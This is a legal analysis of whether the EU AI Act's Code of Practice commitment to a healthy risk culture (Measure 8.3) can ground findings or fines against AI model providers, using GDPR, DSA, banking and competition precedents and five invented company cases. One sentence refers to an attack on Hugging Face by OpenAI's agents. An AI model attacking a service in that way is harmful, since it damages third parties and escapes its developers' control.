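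In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of its chatbot Grok before adding it to the platform. In February, the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling could harm users, and that it had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

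The TikTok case comes closest to a case about risk culture, because disregarding warning signs is partly a matter of how an organisation behaves. However, the Commission's criticism is that TikTok's risk assessment was incomplete, so the Commission does not have to explain why managers disregarded the signs. A final decision on that basis would be a strong precedent for a case under Article 55, but more for one about inadequate assessment than for one about culture.

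The Commission has also settled DSA cases through commitments. On the day it fined X, it secured binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency (Brandstätter and Newman, 2025, *X fined €120m for breach of EU's Digital Services Act*).

### Data protection

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep personal data secure. "Appropriate" depends on the risk, the state of the art and the cost, among other things. Authorities have fined companies under Article 32 for years, even though its wording is almost as open as that of Measure 8.3.

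In 2019, Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 €9.55 million for having no adequate procedure for checking callers' identities. Callers could obtain a customer's information by giving only the customer's name and date of birth. A court in Bonn agreed that 1&1 had committed an infringement but cut the fine to €900,000.

Evidence about resources and ignored warnings was more prominent in a British case from October 2025, under a law with essentially the same wording. The UK's Information Commissioner fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million after hackers stole the data of more than six million people. An alert had gone off within ten minutes, but Capita took 58 hours to isolate the infected device, when its target was one hour. The team that handled alerts was understaffed, and testers had reported one of the weaknesses at least three times before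 the attack.

The Commissioner relied on understaffing and unanswered warnings to show that Capita's organisational measures were inadequate. It did not need to find a poor risk culture, though a bank supervisor might have described the same failings that way. AI developers also receive alerts and test results that someone has to act on, so the AI Office could look for the same kind of evidence.

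#### Fault without the management's knowledge

The case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) began in June 2017, when Berlin's data protection authority inspected a large property company on site. It found that the company was storing tenants' personal data, such as tax and health insurance records, in an archive with no clear safeguards for erasing data the company no longer needed. The authority asked the company to erase the documents by the end of the year. The company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons.

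The authority inspected the company again in March 2019 and fined it €14.385 million that October for intentionally failing to take the necessary measures. A Berlin court closed the case, partly because German law required the authority to attribute the infringement to a representative of the company. A higher court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allows this requirement and whether a fine requires fault.

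The Court decided both points:

- An authority can fine a company without first attributing the infringement to an identified person. The company is responsible for anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf.
- The authority must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It is enough that the company "could not be unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", even if it did not know that it was breaking the GDPR. The management does not need to have acted or even known.

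The Court did not decide whether the fine itself was justified, which was a matter for the German courts.

This reasoning should carry over to the AI Act fairly well. Article 101 expressly requires intent or negligence, and the Court based its statement about management on older competition cases, so the principle is not limited to data protection. But the judgment does not make it easier to prove an infringement. If the AI Act does not require a healthy risk culture, lacking one is not an infringement, however much the managers knew.

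#### A breach does not prove that measures were inadequate

In 2019, hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published the data of more than six million people. One of those people sued the agency for about €510 because she feared somebody would misuse her data. The case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024), a case note, describes it as the first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements.

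The Court held that the hack alone did not prove that the agency's measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage risks, not to eliminate them, and the agency must have a chance to show that it did enough. By the same logic, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would not alone prove that OpenAI had assessed its risks badly.

But the Court also held that a national court must examine the content of an organisation's measures, how the organisation applied them and what practical effect they had, not just how it intended to meet its duty. If the Court took the same approach to Article 55, an AI company could not defend itself with a reporting policy that nobody used.

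An expert's report also cannot settle the question automatically. If the same applies under the AI Act, a favourable audit of a company's governance would help the company but would not prevent the Commission from making its own assessment.

The Court also held that the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate. This part is less likely to carry over, because the Court relied on the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate its compliance. The ruling also concerned a claim for damages, although the Court called the underlying rule one "of general application".

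The duty to demonstrate compliance in Article 55(2) of the AI Act is narrower. The Commission could still argue by analogy that a company has to explain how its arrangements work. But in a case that may end in a fine, the Commission should expect to have to prove the infringement, as it does in competition cases, so resting a fine on the company's failure to prove that its culture was healthy would be risky.

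### What carries over to the AI Office

All these regulators can visit the companies they supervise, while the Commission cannot inspect model providers under Chapter V of the AI Act. This may be the most important difference for supervising culture. APRA's panel probably could not have discovered that people at Commonwealth Bank were too collegial by reading only what the bank chose to send.

One partial workaround is for an AI company to commission an independent review of its culture, as ANZ's board did, and give the reviewers access to staff and internal messages. The AI Office could suggest such a review in a dialogue and later request the report under Article 91 of the AI Act, so far as it is relevant to compliance. Letting the company choose the reviewers is a weakness, but ANZ's review still reached uncomfortable conclusions.

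Continuous supervision is easier to adapt to AI developers. Bank supervisors see the same managers every year, so they can tell whether a problem from last year's review is still there. The AI Office could use signatories' filings and its dialogues with them to keep a record of what it asked each company, what the company promised and whether anything changed. It can't insist on attending board meetings, but a company is free to invite it.

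The AI Office has fewer companies to compare, though. The ECB directly supervises more than 100 banks and can see which arrangements tend to work. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, and an arrangement they all share may still be inadequate.

Bank supervisors have licensing powers that the Commission lacks over AI developers. A bank needs permission to operate, and its supervisor can ultimately withdraw it. The ECB also assesses whether board members and other key people are suitable, and can reassess them if something goes wrong. An AI developer needs no licence to train or release a model, and the Commission cannot reject its choice of Chief Risk Officer.

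The Commission also has no equivalent of APRA's add-on, which put pressure on the bank until it made the changes. A fine under the AI Act punishes past conduct, and the Commission apparently cannot impose daily penalties on model providers.

Binding commitments are the best substitute. As part of them, a company could promise to pay for an independent reviewer who reports to the AI Office every six months for three years, much as Promontory reported on Commonwealth Bank's progress. However, the company would have to offer this voluntarily, and it is unlikely to do so unless it believes the Commission could otherwise prove an infringement.

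## Can a vague culture commitment ground a finding of noncompliance?

A vague culture commitment probably cannot ground a finding of noncompliance on its own. A signatory that ignores Measure 8.3 breaks its promise to promote a healthy risk culture, but the Commission would struggle to prove an infringement of the AI Act without something more concrete, such as a failed risk assessment or a false answer.

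Neither the Commission nor any court has decided this question, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any proceedings against a model provider. Any answer is therefore legal analysis that a court could reject.

No scholar seems to have published an argument about Measure 8.3 itself, but scholars disagree about the legal effect of the Code as a whole. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that complying with the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that the Code "cannot discharge a duty", because only harmonised standards create that presumption. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus support the second view. The disagreement matters less than it seems for a company that ignores Measure 8.3, because a presumption would protect companies that follow the Code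 without putting all others in breach of the Act.

Christoph Winter, general editor of the first scholarly commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, says that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). Article 55 is a good example.

### The argument for yes

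The Commission's best argument would run as follows:

1. Article 55(1) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks.
2. Mitigating a risk includes governance, meaning how a company assigns responsibility and makes decisions about the risk.
3. The Code states what adequate governance is.
4. A signatory that ignores Measure 8.3 has not shown that its mitigation is adequate.
5. The signatory therefore infringes Article 55(1).

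### Does mitigation include governance?

Article 55(1) clearly requires companies to mitigate risks, but is less clear about which ones. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act leaves systemic risk an "open-ended and shifting category" and lets private companies make key decisions about what that category includes. A company could therefore say it did not know which risks its managers had to take seriously.

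That objection is convincing for diffuse harms, such as a gradual decline in the quality of democratic debate. It fails for the risks the Code specifies, such as help with biological weapons, because every signatory has agreed to identify those.

The claim that mitigation includes governance has good support. Recital 114 of the Act mentions accountability and governance processes, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* cites Article 55(1) and that recital as the legal basis for Commitment 8. The drafters evidently saw the promise about culture as falling within the Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, also finds that culture, leadership structure and incentives affect how companies manage risk.

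Governance is even more important because the Code lets each provider set its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin write in *GPAI Code of Practice* that this leaves "too much room for interpretation", although they count the Code's rules on internal risk governance among its strengths. The criteria offer little protection if the people applying them are under pressure to launch.

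However, something can affect mitigation without being part of it. Tiredness affects how well people drive, but someone who drives carefully after three hours of sleep has not broken a law that requires careful driving. When EU legislators wanted lorry drivers to rest, they wrote separate rules, including one that requires a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. They also wrote separate rules on the governance of banks and the compliance departments of large online platforms, but none on the governance of model providers.

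Recital 114 partly answers this objection, so a court could well accept that assigning responsibility is part of the duty. But the recital does not mention culture, which is easier to describe as a cause of good or bad mitigation.

### Does the Code state what adequate governance is?

The Code is voluntary, and the Commission's assessment that it is adequate does not make it the only adequate approach. Recital (f) of the Code encourages alternatives. Signatories recognise that if a provider achieves equal or better safety by more efficient means, those means deserve consideration for wider adoption.

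The Commission can reply that a signatory chose this standard itself. A company that has told the AI Office it relies on the Code has little basis to object when officials use the Code as their starting point, and it can still explain how it manages culture differently if it does.

A more serious problem is that the Code gives little detail on how much a company has to do. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Safety and Security chapter for providing "insufficient operational guidance" on turning its high-level requirements into effective risk management. That criticism concerns frameworks and risk thresholds, which the Code covers in much more detail than culture.

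The Code's glossary makes the commitment a little less vague. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Measure 8.3 requires "appropriate measures", so a training video that nobody watches does not count, because it is not suitable for that purpose. But companies can also claim that a measure is not "necessary". A small developer whose engineers already argue openly with the chief executive every week can say that it does not need an anonymous survey.

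The glossary also makes it harder to treat the seven indicators as requirements. It defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Measures 8.1 and 8.2 use forms of that word to introduce the four responsibilities and the four kinds of resources, respectively, but Measure 8.3 instead refers to "examples of indicators".

### What does it take to break a promise to "promote"?

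A company will point out that it promised only to promote a healthy culture, which is different from promising to have one. Many European legal systems distinguish between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make an effort. For example, a surgeon normally has a duty to operate competently but no duty to cure the patient.

A commitment to "promote" something requires only effort, but a signatory that has done nothing about culture has breached even that duty. One that punishes people for raising concerns is in a worse position, because it is working against what it promised to promote. The word "promote" therefore protects companies that tried and failed, and perhaps those that tried half-heartedly, but not those that ignored the Measure.

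One missing indicator proves very little, but if all seven are missing and the company cannot name anything else it has done, the Commission can reasonably conclude that the company did nothing. A company that made a real effort should have some record of it, because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their measures.

The Commission can therefore show quite convincingly that a signatory broke Measure 8.3, at least in extreme cases. It is harder to show from this that the signatory also broke the Act.

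### "Not shown" does not mean "not done"

Suppose a signatory has no evidence of any work on culture, but the AI Office checks all its risk assessments and finds them sound. The signatory has not shown that its governance is adequate, but that does not mean it breached Article 55(1) by failing to assess or mitigate a risk.

The gap matters because the Commission has to prove the infringement. In *E.ON Energie* (2012), a competition case, the Court of Justice confirmed that companies facing a fine are presumed innocent, so a court that still has doubts must decide in the company's favour. The Court would very likely apply the same rule to fines under the AI Act, so a company would not have to prove that its culture is healthy, even if it had promised to promote a healthy one.

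Article 55(2) does not close this gap, because it requires a company to demonstrate an alternative only for something that Article 55(1) requires.

The argument that a vague culture commitment can ground a finding of noncompliance therefore fails at its last step, unless the Commission can add evidence that a particular assessment or mitigation was inadequate.

### Could a company have foreseen the fine?

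Even if a court accepted every step, the company could also invoke Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights in its defence. Article 49 prohibits punishing people for conduct that was not an offence when they engaged in it. The courts have inferred that a law must define offences and penalties clearly enough for people to foresee what it punishes. Article 49 refers to criminal offences, but the EU courts have applied the same principle to competition fines and would probably apply it to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

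The company could quote several sources in its defense. Carey concludes that the concept of systemic risk undermines the Act's own attempts at legal certainty. The Commission's general guidance states that the Act does not require any particular internal governance. The law firm Paul, Weiss told clients in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the final Code had less detail on risk frameworks than earlier versions and that "for now there is a lack of clarity".

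Still, open-ended wording does not make a penalty unlawful. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a case before the European Court of Human Rights, a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C that only pharmacists were allowed to sell. He argued that the legal definition of a medicinal product was too vague for him to know that he could not sell them. The Court disagreed, holding that many laws are unavoidably vague and that professionals can be expected to take special care and get legal advice. The Court of Justice adopted this reasoning for companies in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case.

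A large AI developer has excellent lawyers, so it would struggle to claim that the question never came up. In the same memo, Paul, Weiss advised providers to consider carefully what the Code requires as best practice, especially because the Act imposes "standalone obligations" for models with systemic risk.

But the Commission lacks the kind of case law that existed in *Cantoni*. French courts had already ruled consistently on products like the ones in the supermarket, so a lawyer could have warned the manager. No court has interpreted Article 55 of the AI Act, so a lawyer advising a company today could only guess how a court would read it.

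The Commission can sometimes impose a fine without a precedent. In *AstraZeneca* (2012), the Court of Justice upheld a fine on a drug company that had misled patent offices to keep competitors off the market. No earlier decision had dealt with such conduct, but the company should have expected it to be unlawful. By analogy, an AI company that orders its engineers to stop writing down safety concerns could expect to be found in breach of a duty to assess risks, but it could not expect the same for surveying its staff every three years instead of every year.

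EU consumer law has a stricter test for when a broken commitment counts as misleading. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* recounts how the EU became more open to self-regulation after the directive on unfair commercial practices provided a regulatory backstop. Under that directive, a trader that breaks a code of conduct it claims to follow can be found to have misled consumers, but only if the commitment is firm, verifiable and "not aspirational". Measure 8.3 would struggle to pass that test. The directive does not govern the AI Act, but it shows that when EU legislators last expressly addressed the question in consumer law, they did not want vague promises in a code to lead to penalties.

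#### A finding without a fine

The Commission can reduce the problem of foreseeability by finding an infringement without imposing a fine. In 2014 it found that Motorola Mobility had abused its dominant position by seeking an injunction against Apple over a patent essential to a technical standard. The decision clarified the law for everyone else, but the Commission did not fine Motorola because no EU court had ruled on such injunctions and national courts had reached different conclusions.

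A similar decision about risk culture would be much easier to defend than a fine of €600 million, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows such a decision. Competition law has a separate provision for finding an infringement, whereas Article 101 of the Act mentions findings only as a condition for fining a model provider. The Commission could impose a very small fine instead, but Article 101 also requires fines to be "dissuasive".

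#### Negligence

The Commission also has to show at least negligence, and industry practice is a poor guide to what a careful company does about culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that providers neglect risk culture, with 8 of 12 scoring 10% or lower. The scoring was not especially strict, since xAI received 50% for a clear commitment to reducing risk after stating that it "seriously considers safety and security" when developing models.

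Doing as much as its competitors is a weak defence for a company accused of negligence, because a whole industry can be careless. The scores also measure what companies publish, which may be less than what they do. But the scores make it difficult for the Commission to identify an accepted standard that the company fell short of. The Code's glossary defines a "best practice" as one that model providers themselves accept as best, and they may not have accepted any for risk culture.

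Negligence is much easier to prove when the company had a specific warning. For example, if the board received a report that testers were afraid to speak up and did not discuss it, the Commission does not need to compare the company with its competitors to prove negligence.

### How far purposive interpretation goes

The Commission's lawyers would rely heavily on recital (i) of the Code. In it, signatories recognise that "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation is particularly important" because AI is developing quickly and the text has to remain effective.

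Interpreting Measure 8.3 in light of its purpose is a strong answer to literal readings. For example, the indicator on retaliation does not literally cover an engineer whom the company dismisses for warning her own manager. But the measure's purpose is to get warnings about systemic risk to people who can act on them, so it should protect her too. The company accepted this method of interpretation when it signed, so it has little ground to object when the AI Office uses it.

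Purposive interpretation can also help companies. If the Measure's purpose is to mitigate systemic risk, a company whose staff constantly raise concerns has achieved that purpose, even if it forgot one annual notice about its whistleblower policy.

The main limit of recital (i) is that it governs the interpretation of the Code, while a fine requires an infringement of the Act. The Court of Justice would also consider the purpose of Article 55, as it does with all EU legislation. That could persuade it that a company which systematically suppresses warnings is not assessing its risks "continuously", as Recital 114 of the Act puts it. But the Court is more cautious when penalties are at stake. In *Criminal proceedings against X* (1996), it held that courts may not apply criminal provisions broadly to a defendant's disadvantage. The more the Commission relies on purpose to get from "mitigate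 systemic risks" to "maintain a healthy culture", the more open it is to an objection on that ground.

Purpose is therefore enough to show that a company broke the spirit of the Code as well as its letter. It also strengthens an Article 55 case that already has other evidence, but is unlikely to be enough for one on its own.

### Five routes, from firm to weak

The Commission does not have to rely on Measure 8.3 alone. The table ranks five ways a company's governance or culture could contribute to a fine. They get weaker the more the Commission has to judge the culture itself. The ranking is a matter of legal opinion.

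| Route | What the Commission has to prove | How much it has to judge the culture | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about culture | The answer to a formal request was incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Not at all | Firm |
| Defying an order on governance | The company did not carry out a measure that the Commission requested | Not at all | Firm if the order is lawful |
| Missing responsibilities under Measure 8.1 | Nobody holds a responsibility without which the company cannot manage systemic risk | Very little | Arguable |
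| Culture as supporting evidence | A particular risk assessment or mitigation failed, and the culture helps explain why | Partly | Firm on the failure, weaker on the culture |
| Measure 8.3 alone | The company did not promote a healthy culture, and this by itself infringes Article 55 | Entirely | Weak |

**A false answer** is the firmest basis because the Commission only has to compare the answer with the facts. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information during the review of its takeover of WhatsApp, although it did not reverse its approval.

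**Defying an order** is almost as straightforward to prove. Suppose the Commission evaluates a model, finds a serious biological risk, and requests that the company repeat its test and have someone outside the research department approve the result. If the Head of Research approves it anyway, the Commission needs little more than the request and the signature to show noncompliance.

The company's best defence would be that the order was unlawful. It would have to raise this early, because companies normally have about two months to challenge a Commission decision in court and generally cannot dispute it later if they miss the deadline. A "request" under Article 93 probably counts as such a decision, since ignoring it can lead to a fine, but this is untested. The Commission would have difficulty issuing such an order in the first place, because it has only narrow powers to order changes in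 governance.

A failure to assign responsibilities is easier to prove than a poor culture and closer to what Recital 114 describes. If no one at the company is responsible for managing systemic risk, it is hard to see how the company could mitigate that risk continuously. But the Commission would have a weaker case if somebody did the work without a formal title. Either way, it would have to persuade a court that a gap in the organisation infringes Article 55 even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

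**Culture as supporting evidence** ranks fourth only because culture plays a secondary role. A case about a failed risk assessment can be stronger overall than one about missing responsibilities, because it requires no new theory of governance. Evidence of ignored warnings can show that the company was negligent, that the problem lasted for years, and that the infringement was serious, but it cannot replace proof of the failure itself. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as Bloomberg's sources described, it will test this route.

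A case based on **Measure 8.3 alone** would face all the problems discussed above. The Commission would have to persuade a court that Article 55 covers culture, that the company could have foreseen this, and that a company can breach a duty to mitigate risks even when nobody can name a risk it failed to mitigate. The Commission might win against a company that did nothing for years, but this would be an odd case to bring first.

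### Five hypothetical cases

The following companies are invented. Each is a signatory with a turnover of several billion euros and a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

#### No independent risk executive

The company discloses in its Framework that its Head of Research is also its Chief Risk Officer. A board committee reviews her risk assessments, and the AI Office has found nothing wrong with them.

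The Commission should not find an infringement. The company loses the presumption in Measure 8.1, but it can still show that its responsibilities are clear and suitable. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* anticipated this kind of conflict. It warned that the Code's compliance and audit structures may not fit a company's existing "responsibility concepts", but noted that providers have some leeway in how they implement the Code.

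The AI Office should ask why the company combined two roles that the Code separates and what happens when the Head of Research disagrees with the Chief Risk Officer. The answer would be more worrying if the board committee had never rejected or amended one of her assessments.

The result could change if nobody monitored risk at all. The company would then have broken Measure 8.1 itself, which lists monitoring among the minimum responsibilities. The Commission would have a reasonable, though untested, argument that the company also infringed Article 55.

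#### Dismissal of an employee who reported to the AI Office

An engineer in Dublin tells the AI Office that her company skipped a test for dangerous biological capabilities. Two weeks later the company finds out and dismisses her, citing "loss of trust".

Dismissing somebody for giving information to the regulator is the clearest breach of Measure 8.3 among the five cases. The company only has to "promote" a healthy culture, and non-retaliation is only an example of one, but such a dismissal does the opposite of promoting it.

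The dismissal alone probably does not infringe Article 55, because it did not cause the company to skip the test. The Commission might argue that the dismissal infringes Article 87, which applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports about the Act. That argument is weak, because Article 87 refers to protections that national law must provide, and the Commission's exclusive powers over model providers cover only Chapter V. The engineer would have to bring her claim in an Irish court or tribunal.

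The Commission should therefore investigate what she reported. If the company skipped the test, the Commission has a strong Article 55 case. The dismissal would help show that the company acted knowingly, and would also justify a higher fine. If the company ran the test properly, the Commission should not impose a fine, however badly the company treated her. It should still ask how many other employees have raised concerns since the dismissal.

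#### A survey shows widespread fear, and management ignores it

In an anonymous survey, 65% of the people who test models say they would not tell their manager about a serious safety problem. The board receives the results in January, but by December it has neither discussed them nor changed anything.

This case is the hardest because the company did run a survey, as the Code recommends. But the indicator requires surveys to *find* that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and this one found the opposite. The company then did nothing for eleven months, which is hard to describe as promoting a healthy culture, so it has probably broken Measure 8.3. It would also have trouble denying negligence, because its board had the figures.

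The Commission would have a better argument under Article 55 here than in the other cases about culture alone. If a company relies on its testers to assess risk and knows that most of them would hide a serious problem, it has reason to doubt its risk assessments. If it then releases another model based on those assessments without checking them, it has arguably failed to assess risk properly, even if the model turns out to be safe.

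A court might accept a finding of noncompliance based on a vague culture commitment, but the Commission should not impose a fine on that basis yet. It should first ask the company for the concerns and test results behind each release since January. If a tester noticed a flaw and kept quiet, the Commission has a concrete failure and a good explanation for it. If the Commission finds nothing, it should ask the company to commit to having outsiders repeat the most important tests and to running the survey again within six months.

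#### The company claims surveys that it never ran

The AI Office sends a formal request under Article 91 for the results of any staff survey on systemic risk. The company replies that it surveys staff every year and that 90% feel comfortable raising concerns. A former employee later tells the Office that no such survey exists, and the company cannot produce a questionnaire.

This is the easiest of the five cases. The Commission can fine the company for an incorrect answer, even though surveys are optional under the Code. A company that truthfully replied that it had never run a survey would not have committed an infringement.

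The company might say its legal department relied on a mistaken email from human resources. That could rule out intent but probably not negligence, since anyone who checked would have noticed there were no results to attach.

This ground for a fine would not apply if the company had made the same claim only in its Framework or in an informal dialogue. In that case, the Office should repeat the question in a formal request. The company would then have to correct the claim or risk a fine.

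#### A chief executive mocks the rules, but the documents are in order

At an all-staff meeting, the chief executive calls the Framework "homework for Brussels" and jokes that the risk team should be renamed the "department of no", and somebody leaks a recording. But the company has separated its roles as Measure 8.1 suggests, it answers reports from staff within a week, and in the spring it delayed a launch by a month because a tester objected.

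The Commission should not find an infringement. The chief executive clearly sets a poor tone, and tone from the top is the first indicator in Measure 8.3. But the indicators are only examples, and the delayed launch is better evidence of how the company treats risk than a joke is. The Charter also protects the chief executive's freedom of expression, including the freedom to criticise EU regulation. Fining a company because its leader is rude about the rules would help people argue that the AI Act is about obedience rather than safety.

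The AI Office can still use the recording to decide what to ask next. It could check whether the number of internal reports fell after the meeting, and whether managers have since overruled the risk team more often. If the company later released a model without an important test, and a product manager had written "we don't do homework" next to the tester's objection, the infringement would be the missing test. The joke in the recording would no longer be harmless, because it would help explain why nobody had insisted on the test.
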